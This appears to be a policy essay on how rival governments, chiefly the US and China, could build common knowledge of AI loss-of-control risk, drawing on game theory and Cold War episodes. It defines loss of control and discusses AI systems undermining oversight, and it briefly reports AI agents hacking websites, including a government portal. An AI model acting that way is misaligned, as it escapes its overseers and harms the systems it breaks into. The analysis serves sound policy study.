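# Creating common knowledge of AI loss-of-control risk among rival governments

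## What rival governments would have to know about each other

Common knowledge of AI loss-of-control risk is a state of affairs between rival governments in which each believes that people could lose control of advanced AI, each knows that the other believes it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. It matters because fear alone may not change what a government does. Suppose that officials in Washington have concluded that an AI system now in training could slip beyond anyone's power to correct or stop it, and that officials in Beijing have concluded the same about a system of theirs. Either government would slow down if the other did. But the Americans suspect that the Chinese are not worried, the Chinese suspect the same of the Americans, and slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a rival that runs the risk anyway. So both keep racing, and each reads the other's speed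 as confirmation. (Game theorists call a situation with these preferences an assurance game, or stag hunt.)

In November 2026, President Donald Trump and a Chinese scholar each described the other's country as the one without restraints on AI. In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, Trump said that he did not mind guardrails on AI but would not accept "a deep second position" behind China, which, according to him, had none (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). A day later, the state-run newspaper Global Times quoted Xiao Qian, deputy head of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, in an article that the Chinese news portal Phoenix republished (凤凰网, *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026)). Xiao said that many American technology firms see AI as a winner-takes-all contest and treat regulation as a drag, while China has already built a fairly complete set of rules. She is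 a scholar and was talking about firms, so her words are weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks.

That record contains less evidence of a shared fear. In September Trump told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. By November he was calling the risks manageable, which still falls short of fear. If one of the two governments does not fear losing control of AI, there is no misunderstanding to clear up, and understanding each other's views more accurately would probably make both race harder.

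*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents two conflicting views of where the danger of an AGI race lies, though in both, states act on guesses about their rivals. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety, so a faster race makes accidents more likely. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which neither side can tell how far the other has got, and she thinks a faster and more transparent race might even give both sides a shared understanding of the risks.

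### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI system any longer and getting control back would be "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because its second condition is strict enough to reserve the term for catastrophes. The paper bases its emergency response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Responders can still attempt something if regaining control is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, the outcome is permanent, though not necessarily extinction.

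Other definitions are looser. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites one from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, under which control is lost when a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can neither prevent unwanted outcomes nor return it to an earlier safe state. The same paper notes that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail is, technically, a loss-of-control event, and a policy practitioner interviewed for it called the term "poorly defined to date". In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. That arguably meets the Institute's definition, but it does not meet the one that Bengio and colleagues use unless regaining control proved ruinously expensive. Two governments could therefore sign the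 same statement about loss of control while one meant a misbehaving agent and the other meant the end of human government.

Nor is a robot takeover the only form the danger could take. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) complains that the existing definitions never explain "control" itself, and argues that humans can lose it without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would do. A politician who dismisses takeover has therefore dismissed one version. Another version is passive: people hand over important decisions until they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues set this aside and concentrate on active loss, where systems undermine oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure among the causes of the passive kind, which means that a race can produce the loss without a single disobedient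 machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a military case in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*: without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

Misuse is a separate danger from loss of control. If a terrorist group gets an obedient AI system to help design a pathogen, the system is still under control, but the wrong people control it. The two dangers can overlap, since somebody could also set a system loose on purpose. Bengio and colleagues allow for people who would do this out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise includes scenarios ranging from accidental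 to intentional. The useful test is whether anyone can steer or stop the system afterwards, regardless of who caused the incident.

A rival's dominance is a separate danger, and one that governments are more likely to confuse with loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that a state racing for superiority endangers every state if it loses control of its AI, and threatens its rivals directly if it succeeds and keeps control. An ambitious American project is therefore frightening to Beijing either way. But if Washington learns how much Beijing fears American dominance, it mainly learns that it has an advantage worth keeping. A system outside anyone's control would be bad for both, so admitting to that fear also reveals a common interest. When an official says that AI is dangerous, the listener has to work out whether the official fears loss of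 control or the other country's dominance.

### Knowing, and knowing that the other knows

A government's first-order beliefs are about the danger itself, and its higher-order beliefs are about what other governments believe, including what they believe about that government. Even in ordinary settings, what people believe can differ from what others think they believe.

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, each own half of a house and share its central wall. Both know that the wall has a crack, which makes the crack mutual knowledge. Each would pay half the cost of a repair, but not all of it. Ana may think that Ben has not noticed the crack, and so she does not call a builder. One evening she sees him through the window, measuring it. Now she knows that he knows, but he did not see her, so he may still think she has not noticed. If that makes him unwilling to set money aside, the wall will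 still not be repaired. Private letters from a surveyor to each of them would not solve the problem either, because neither would know about the other's letter.

Suppose instead that the surveyor stands in the hallway with both of them and points at the crack. Ana sees it, sees Ben see it, and sees that he is watching her see it. Neither has to work through the steps, because they all follow from that one moment. A public event is one that both sides see while seeing that the other sees it. Such events are the usual way to get from mutual knowledge to common knowledge, where the chain of "each knows that the other knows" has no end.

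Espionage can teach a government a great deal about its rival, but almost none of it can become common knowledge while the source stays secret. Suppose American intelligence obtained a secret Chinese assessment that treats loss of control as a grave danger, and Chinese intelligence obtained a similar American one. Each government would then know that the other shares its fear. But neither could mention what it had read without exposing its source, and neither would realise that its own assessment had leaked. Officials in Beijing would go on assuming that the Americans think China reckless, and would expect them to race for that reason.

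If the two presidents stood side by side and read out a joint statement that each feared losing control of AI, neither could later suppose that the other had missed it. The ceremony would make it common knowledge that both had said the words, but their fear would become common knowledge only to the extent that each found the other's words credible. Governments are never certain of such things, so theorists also use a weaker standard, common p-belief, in which each government need only assign a probability of at least p to every step in the chain of beliefs about what the other believes.

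### What it means for a government to believe something

The discussion so far treats each government as having a single view, but a Chinese analyst who wants to know what the United States believes could cite any of three different statements. In November 2026 Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that super intelligence was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given more specific aims for a new dialogue with China. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists among them preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. Also in November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

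One workable answer is that a government believes control could be lost, for a given decision, when the people with power over that decision plan as if it were true. For halting a training run, those people are the head of government and whoever can give orders to the laboratories. For rules on the use of weapons, commanders matter more. Advisers and legislators matter to the extent that they can influence or bind the people who decide. One ministry may therefore believe what another does not, and a rival has to work out which of them matters. Who holds power over a decision also depends on the political system. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump said in the CBS interview that whatever President Xi Jinping says is law in China, and that his own word is strong but not quite that strong. There is some truth in this, although a closed system also hides any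 disagreement with the leader.

Such beliefs affect what governments do whether or not they are true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, because leaders who fear that a rival's AI will soon make a disarming first strike possible may attack first, even if no such strike could ever work.

Outsiders have to infer beliefs from traces, and every kind of trace has a defect.

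Laws are public and take effort to pass, but governments pass them for many reasons. Xiao cites Chinese rules on human-like AI and on AI agents as proof of seriousness. An American official could still doubt that fear of losing control motivated these rules, since those on human-like AI may have more to do with consumer protection or censorship. A Chinese official could find it just as hard to interpret the order Trump signed in December 2025, which, as Lautier notes, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order might reflect indifference to the danger or a disagreement about who should regulate AI.

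A government's spending on AI risk is harder to fake than its statements. But much of that spending is secret, and testing AI systems also improves cyber defence, so funding it doesn't necessarily show concern about loss of control. Internal papers are the best evidence of what a government itself believes (its first-order belief), because they aren't written for a foreign audience. Historians usually don't see these papers until decades later, so the evidence of belief is better for the Cold War cases than for anything from 2026.

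Conduct may be the most misleading evidence of whether a government fears losing control of AI, although it seems the most reliable. A government that does not fear losing control will race, but so will one that fears it badly and expects its rival to race. The rival cannot tell the two apart by watching data centres. American limits on chip sales to China are ambiguous in the same way, since they would also make sense for a government that worries only about dominance.

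Speeches are the easiest evidence to produce, and politicians shape them for voters as much as for rivals. Unlike a secret memorandum, though, a speech can become common knowledge as soon as a leader gives it. The evidence that best reveals a belief is mostly evidence that the other side cannot openly share, and most attempts to spread a fear between rivals eventually face this problem.

### Five questions for every case

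Crises, scientific exchanges, joint reports and summits have all given rivals a chance to learn each other's fears. The same five questions apply to all four.

1. Did each government hold the belief? The answer may differ between the two sides, and between a leader and the agencies below. In nuclear cases the matching belief is usually that a war could start, or a weapon go off, without anyone in authority having chosen it.

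2. Did each know that the other held it? The evidence has to come from the observer's side, from intelligence assessments, memoirs or minutes. A sincere speech in Moscow or Beijing does not count for much if nobody in Washington believed it.

3. Was there one public text or event, in the same words? After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua had Xi telling Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints the two accounts together, and they do not commit anyone to the same thing: Bessent's concerns military decisions, while Xi's sentence covers AI in general. The agreement that Bessent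 described appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA reports.

4. Did professing the belief cost anything? A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take if it did not hold the belief. Xi also called for AI to stay "under human control" at the White House in September, in the words that give The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) its title. A sceptic in Washington can answer that a country trying to catch up gains whenever the leader slows down, so the appeal would be worth making even without the fear. Trump came close to saying so that month, when he told the technology conference that people who attack AI were playing into the hands of others who do not want it to happen, possibly including China. Publishing an embarrassing accident, stopping a valuable training run or letting in foreign inspectors would be harder to explain away.

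5. What conduct changed? A change that follows a shared declaration may have another cause. Trump's softer words on guardrails came just after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, and Xiao pointed to the timing herself. The absence of change is ambiguous too, since two frightened governments that do not trust each other's fear will behave much like two governments that feel none.

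## How shared belief forms and fails in coordination theory

In a simple game, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The game shows how confident a state that sees the danger (an "aware" state) must be that its rival will restrain itself before restraint is the better choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to an aware state and to an unaware one. The numbers are invented, and different numbers would change how much confidence is needed.

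| Outcome | Worth to an aware state | Worth to an unaware state |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability, in an aware state's estimate, that its rival will restrain. The state's expected payoff is 4p if it restrains and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it races. Restraining is at least as good as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. The threshold is above one half because an aware state loses 2 points by restraining when its rival races, but gains only 1 by restraining when its rival restrains. An unaware state races whatever p is, because racing gives it 5 rather than 4 if its rival restrains and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races.

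Suppose that Washington is aware and 90% sure that Beijing is aware too. If every aware state restrained, Washington could expect 3.6 points from restraint and 2.9 from racing, so it would restrain. But suppose Washington also knows that Beijing sees only a 50% chance that Washington is aware. An unaware Washington would certainly race, so Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 50% at most, below the 2/3 it needs in order to restrain. Beijing therefore races even if it is aware, and it would race anyway if it were unaware. Washington can work this out, so it should race too, for 2 points instead of 0. Better intelligence about Chinese fears could raise Washington's 90% to 99% without changing this result. For Washington to restrain, Beijing's 50% estimate would have to rise, and Washington would have to know that it had.

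### Chains of knowledge

David Hume argued in 1740 that people need to know what to expect of one another before they can act together by convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* recounts. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how such expectations could arise. In his example, two people have to break off a conversation, and one says he will come back to the same place tomorrow. Both then have reason to believe he said so. Because he said it face to face, his statement also indicates to both that they both have this reason, and that he will return. If each credits the other with similar background knowledge and standards of inference, every further step ("she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe ...") follows from this exchange. These steps are reasons for belief, so nobody has to hold an endless series of thoughts in mind.

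Robert Aumann, a game theorist, defined common knowledge mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He described what a person knows by the set of possibilities they cannot tell apart. Suppose an AI system's true danger score is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and only a 4 is safe. American tests show only whether the score is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Chinese tests can identify a 1 or a 4 but cannot separate 2 from 3. If the true score is 1, both governments know that the system is dangerous, and each knows that the other knows. But the Americans cannot rule out a 2. At 2 the Chinese could not rule out a 3, and at 3 the Americans could not rule out a safe 4. So the Americans do not know that the Chinese know that the Americans know. Aumann's test for common knowledge is to start from the true score, follow every such link, and check whether the fact holds at each score reached.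 Here the links lead to 4, where the system is safe, so the danger is not common knowledge.

Aumann also proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot hold different estimates of the same event once those estimates are common knowledge. If Washington and Beijing started from the same probabilities but now put the chance of loss of control at 30% and 3%, at least one would have to revise its estimate once both were common knowledge. But governments rarely start from the same probabilities, so they can disagree openly without either having to revise.

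### Messages that never settle the matter

Governments mostly communicate by sending messages, and messages are a poor way to produce common knowledge. The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray formalised in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals on separate hilltops can defeat an enemy in the valley if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. The first general learns that the enemy is unprepared. He can tell the second only by messenger, and messengers sometimes get lost.

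A correct plan is one under which neither general ever attacks alone. If such a plan has both attack after some number of messages, the sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if that message never came, which means the plan did not need it. The same reasoning removes each earlier message, until both generals would have to attack with no messages at all, when the second has heard nothing about the enemy. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed that the underlying problem is common knowledge, because whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that where communication may fail, it cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common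 knowledge without it. So under a correct plan neither general ever attacks.

The proof assumes that the generals will tolerate no risk of a lone attack. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) drops that assumption. When both generals are bound to follow orders and messengers are reliable enough, the first can be ordered to attack as soon as he knows that the enemy is unprepared, and the second to attack if he has received a message. They then attack together almost every time the chance arises. The difficulty returns when each general, like a government, decides for himself at the last moment whether to risk his own division.

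The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this harder version in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), and his argument also applies to the two states. Suppose that Beijing is aware of the risk and that, if Washington is too, Washington's computer automatically notifies Beijing. Beijing's computer confirms receipt, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost, which happens to one message in a hundred.

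If Beijing receives nothing, either Washington is unaware or its first message was lost. As long as unawareness is the more common of the two, Beijing thinks American restraint is less likely than not, and it races. If an aware Washington has sent its report and received no confirmation, either the report or the reply was lost. The reply could be lost only if the report arrived, so the report is slightly more likely to be the one lost, at 50.3%. Washington therefore thinks Beijing has more likely than not heard nothing and will race, so Washington races too. The same reasoning applies to Beijing when it has received the report but no answer to its confirmation. It also applies at each later step, so both states race even if ten or fifty messages get through.

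Less communication works better. Morris and Shin let the first general send one message and tell the second not to reply, so silence afterwards means nothing. The sender is 99% sure that the message arrived, the receiver is certain of it, and both know this about each other. With the payoffs in the table, a single unconfirmed message is enough if its chance of getting lost is below one third, though two states can still both race if each expects the other to. A hotline on which officials keep asking whether the last call was understood could, in principle, work less well than one announcement that nobody has to answer.

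### When near-certainty is enough

*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) explains in general why the single message works. A fact is common p-belief when each side assigns a probability of at least p to the fact, to every side doing so, and so on. One event can create common p-belief if, whenever it happens, each side assigns a probability of at least p to the event having happened and to the fact being true.

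Common 2/3-belief that both states are aware can be enough for restraint in this game. Suppose each state restrains exactly when this condition holds. Whenever it holds, each state gives a probability of at least 2/3 to its holding, and therefore to the other's restraint. That meets the threshold, so neither state gains by breaking the rule. The condition does not guarantee restraint, however, because two states that both expect a race will race. In the earlier example, the condition failed at the first level of belief, because Beijing gave only a 50% probability to American awareness and so did not believe strongly enough that both states were aware. Morris and Shin show that in the electronic mail game, common p-belief always fails at some level when p is one half or more.

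*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives reason to doubt that rival governments would both stop racing even if each could measure the danger precisely. In a global game, each player gets a private and slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs. Suppose the value of racing falls steadily as the danger grows, so that a state always races when the danger is low and always stops when it is high, whatever its rival does. In between, it stops only if its rival is likely enough to stop too. A state whose reading is just above the low range knows that the danger is real. But its rival's reading is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is roughly an even chance that the rival sees no reason to stop. Those odds are too poor for the state to risk stopping, so it races. The range in which states race now extends slightly higher, a state just above it faces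 the same odds, and so on.

The process ends only where the danger is great enough that restraint is the better choice against a rival equally likely to race or hold back. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare say this is roughly what "risk dominance" means, the criterion that players must follow as the errors approach zero. In the table, an aware state facing even odds gets 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so two aware states with excellent private measurements race. More accurate tests do not help if each state keeps its results secret. One set of published results, which each knows the other has read, leaves much less room for the even odds this result depends on.

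Approximate common knowledge has another weakness, which affects what rivals should try to agree on. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the two generals have retired and want to meet somewhere along a main street, at the open-air end if it is dry and the restaurant end if it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. Each can pick any point on the street, and each keeps moving his choice towards where the other might be, until the only stable strategy is to go to the same spot whatever the weather. For two governments, this suggests that a rule such as "slow down in proportion to the measured danger" would be fragile even if both trusted the measurements, while a rule such as "stop if the system does X" could still work despite a little doubt.

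### Fear of the other's fear

Thomas Schelling described the same spiral in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A man takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may fire because he thinks the man is about to shoot, or because he thinks the man expects him to shoot. Schelling had nuclear first strikes in mind. If both sides are modestly tempted to strike first, each side's fear of the other's temptation can increase its own, until both are much more tempted than either would have been alone.

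In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states in such situations cooperate more readily when being exploited harms them less, for instance because defence is easier than attack. The same holds in the game. If the value of restraining alone rises from 0 to 1, perhaps because the slower state keeps enough computing power to catch up, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. At a value of 1.5, it falls to 1/3.

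When the threshold is below one half, shared belief depends less on good communication. Morris and Shin report a result by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris for such thresholds, which assumes that both players start from the same probabilities. If there is a 95% probability that both states are aware, and the threshold is 1/3, then their joint awareness is common 1/3-belief at least 90% of the time, however badly they communicate. A state's threshold falls if it would lose less by showing restraint when its rival does not. Reducing that loss can therefore partly replace making fears known. This is probably easier in some cases, because a government can protect its own ability to catch up without persuading anyone.

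If the two governments simply told each other that they were afraid, their statements would be what game theorists call cheap talk, because making them does not directly change either side's payoffs. The table shows why such statements are hard to rely on. An unaware state gets 5 if its rival restrains and 2 if the rival races, so it has reason to profess a fear it does not feel. Even an aware state that has decided to race prefers a restrained rival, because it then gets 3 rather than 2. Every state would therefore claim to be afraid, whatever it believes or intends.

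Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, nearly every state prefers mutual restraint, but a few would arm regardless, and no state knows which kind it faces. Under certain conditions, the small chance of meeting a determined armer makes an arms race certain, through Schelling's spiral. If the states can talk first and determined armers are rare enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of plans that no state gains by abandoning alone) in which an arms race almost never happens. Talk can therefore help states that are already nearly sure of each other, but it offers much less hope to a government that sees a 50% chance that its rival is aware of the risk.

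In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that a trustworthy state can reassure a deeply mistrustful rival by making a concession large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one would accept the risk. Kydd used this to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's arms reductions reassured Western governments at the end of the Cold War.

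In the AI game, a gesture can show that a state is aware of the risk only if an unaware state would lose more by making it. If the gesture would turn a rival from racing to restraint, an aware state gains 2 points, moving from 2 to 4, while an unaware state gains 3, moving from 2 to 5. If the gesture meant the same loss for both, an unaware state would therefore make it whenever an aware one would. Stopping a promising training run would be a greater loss for a government that does not fear the run, because a government that fears it already half wants to stop.

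Bayes' rule can quantify how differently words and acts count as evidence. In this example, a government initially sees a 50% probability that its rival is aware. If 90% of aware governments would make a certain statement and 75% of unaware ones would too, an aware government is 1.2 times as likely to make it. This is the statement's likelihood ratio. Multiplying the even starting odds by 1.2 raises the probability to about 55%. An act that 60% of aware governments would perform, but only 10% of unaware ones, has a ratio of 6 and raises the probability to about 86%. Getting from 50% to the 2/3 that restraint requires takes evidence with a ratio of at least 2. Four statements with a ratio of 1.2 would be just enough if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because a government willing to bluff once is likely to keep bluffing.

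Even the 86% matters only if both sides know of it. If both governments had taken such an act openly, and both knew the starting odds, each aware government could expect the other to restrain with a probability of 86%. Restraint would then be worth 3.4, compared with 2.9 for racing. If they had acted secretly and each had learned of the other's act through spies, neither would have that assurance.

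### What people do with public knowledge

Laboratory experiments suggest that people treat public information differently from private information. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker, reports four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants imagined themselves as a butcher or a baker who could take a safe profit alone or try for a larger one together, at the risk that the partner would not join in. The researchers varied what the players knew about each other's knowledge over four levels. More people took the risk after hearing the news over a loudspeaker than after getting it privately or through a messenger who also told them something about what the partner knew.

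A loudspeaker might prompt people to cooperate without their thinking about other minds, just as the full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) raise this doubt about the earlier studies in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, and test the reasoning directly. They showed people stories and cartoons in which two characters, Edward and Sally, learned of an event in different ways, and asked how sure Edward could be of thoughts such as "Sally knows I'm aware of it". In the first study, with 60 people after exclusions, confidence that Edward knew of a public event averaged 88 out of 100, and was still about 73 for a thought with six layers of knowing. When asked about a tangled sentence with 18 layers, 63% judged the thought justified after a public event, compared with 23% when one character had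 learned of it without the other's knowledge. In the second study, which used cartoons and 57 people, the figures were 90% for a public event and 18% when neither character knew that the other had seen it.

Participants' errors may matter more for rival governments than their correct answers. Where neither character had any evidence about the other, participants still gave unsupported layered beliefs a rating of about one in three. De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as a mild version of the "curse of knowledge", the habit of assuming that others know what one knows oneself. Two of the three researchers made the same mistake while designing the second study, and the third caught it. An official who knows how worried her own government is could easily assume that the rival knows it too. However, the studies used small samples of online volunteers judging a car crash and a spilled coffee,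 and intelligence agencies employ people to catch this sort of error.

### Where the theory may not apply

The philosopher Harvey Lederman doubts that people ever have common knowledge. In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2018), he considers two people looking at the mast of a boat in plain sight of each other. Nobody judges height perfectly, so for all the first person knows, the mast looks slightly shorter to the second, who in turn thinks it might look even shorter to the first. Repeating this reasoning enough times shows that they lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than a height far below the one they both see. If he is right, a joint statement by two presidents cannot produce common knowledge, and common p-belief is the most they could achieve.

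In a companion paper, *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2018), Lederman argues that the generals never attack, and the correspondents fail to coordinate even after fifty messages, because the models treat their rationality as common knowledge. Without that assumption, coordination becomes possible again. This criticism seems fair for the longest chains of belief. De Freitas and colleagues note that people struggle with more than two or three layers, so real officials are unlikely to abandon restraint because of a doubt at the fiftieth. But the example of the 90% and the 50% needs only two layers (what Beijing thinks of Washington, and what Washington knows of that), which any competent staff can work through.

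A more serious difficulty is that racing may be the better choice even for a government that sees the danger. If an aware state also valued racing alone at 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and common knowledge of the danger would change nothing. The game becomes one of assurance only if racing alone is worth less than the 4 from joint restraint. Suppose that a lone racer gets 5 if it keeps control and 0 if it loses control, with the other outcomes unchanged. The chance of losing control must then exceed 20% for joint restraint to be worth more. If the government regards loss of control as a catastrophe worth −10, a chance of about 7% is enough. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability, and know that they agree, while only one prefers joint restraint to racing alone, because the other considers loss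 of control less bad.

Models of AI races disagree on whether more information makes a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed. The risk of disaster rose as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut precautions than one that knows nothing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, found that information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the conditions of the contest.

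Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They reason that if superintelligence would be as decisive as advocates of racing believe, a race also brings a grave risk of war and of losing control, so a state that understands this should prefer joint restraint. On that view, it helps if each side knows that the other grasps the danger. Their argument depends on both governments accepting that the danger grows with the power of superintelligence. A leader who believes in that power but trusts his engineers can deny this.

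Part of the disagreement comes from using "information" in two senses. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman varied what teams know about capabilities, such as who is ahead and by how much. The 2/3 threshold concerns what a state knows about its rival's fear and intentions. A government could in principle reveal how worried it is without revealing how far along its laboratories are. In practice, the most convincing evidence of fear, such as an account of a model that escaped its operators' control, also reveals how capable the model was.

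## Cold War crises and accidents that both sides feared

Shared fear may change rivals' conduct only when both can see that they share it. The Cold War offers a rough test of this idea because some of its dangers were much more visible than others. In October 1962, the Soviet missiles in Cuba were public knowledge, but only Soviet officers knew that a submarine near the American blockade carried a nuclear torpedo.

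| Event | Who saw the danger at the time | When the other side learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion at the Mayak plutonium works, 1957 | Soviet government; the CIA had partial reports | Public in 1976; Moscow admitted it in 1989 |
| Missiles in Cuba, October 1962 | Both governments and the world | During the crisis |
| Tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, 1962 | Soviet and Cuban leaders | 1992 |
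| Nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59, October 1962 | Soviet officers | Public in 2002 |
| False alarm at a Soviet warning centre, September 1983 | Soviet officers | 1990s |
| NATO exercise Able Archer, November 1983 | Both saw the exercise, but not how the other read it | From 1984, partly through a spy; still in dispute |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Soviet government, then all of Europe | Within three days |

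### From the "knot of war" to the hotline

On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy revealed on television that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and announced a naval blockade. Four days later the American embassy in Moscow received a letter to Kennedy from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). Khrushchev wrote that if war broke out, "it would not be in our power to stop it". He compared the crisis to a knotted rope. The harder both men pulled, the tighter the knot would become, until even the man who had tied it could not undo it. He also wrote that they both understood an attack would bring the same in return, and cited their conversation in Vienna the year before as his reason for thinking Kennedy understood this.

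In the same letter Khrushchev insisted that the missiles were purely defensive. Kennedy had just caught him hiding them, so he had little reason to take Khrushchev's word. But Khrushchev's fear was probably believable, because Kennedy was living through the same crisis and because Khrushchev then acted on that fear, even though it hurt his prestige somewhat. On 28 October he agreed to remove the missiles, in a message that Moscow broadcast to the world. In that message, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he also complained that an American spy plane had strayed over Soviet territory at the height of the crisis, when Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

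The White House published Kennedy's answer, *Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), the same afternoon. In it, Kennedy wrote that he and Khrushchev had both been aware that "events could have become unmanageable". Few historical examples come closer to common knowledge of a shared fear, because one leader was telling the other in public what both had known. The two leaders kept secret Kennedy's promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, so the public saw only a Soviet retreat.

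The first practical result was the hotline, which both governments had proposed in some form before the crisis. Washington suggested fast communications between heads of government in April 1962. Moscow proposed something similar in July, but only as part of a general disarmament plan that it would not split up. In December the Americans suggested adopting such measures one at a time. This time the Soviet government agreed, and on 20 June 1963 the two sides signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). The crisis seems to have made the proposal more urgent, and perhaps made Moscow more willing to separate it from its larger programme.

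The link was a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, and each government wrote in its own language. In a statement on the day of the signing, Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to prevent a misunderstanding about their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. A hotline can help one leader explain particular ship movements to another even if it doesn't make a general fear mutually known.

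Khrushchev connected the crisis to a ban on nuclear tests. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that, with Cuba settled, they could solve the "far simpler question" of testing. In his reply, the *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy wrote that he saw no difference between their views on the need to eliminate war. But although both men agreed that they had nearly lost control, they differed on inspections and misunderstood each other about the number on offer. Khrushchev would accept two or three a year and thought an American ambassador had offered to settle for two to four. Kennedy answered that the only numbers the ambassador had mentioned were eight to ten.

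*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how Khrushchev proposed in July 1963 to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would avoid the issue of inspections. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, he ruled out even one inspection, and the negotiators had a treaty ten days later. It is uncertain how much the Cuban missile crisis contributed. Public anger about radioactive fallout was also adding to the pressure for a ban, and both countries had already stopped testing for nearly three years from 1958 without such a crisis. The treaty did not slow weapons development much. Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising extensive underground testing, which continued for three more decades.

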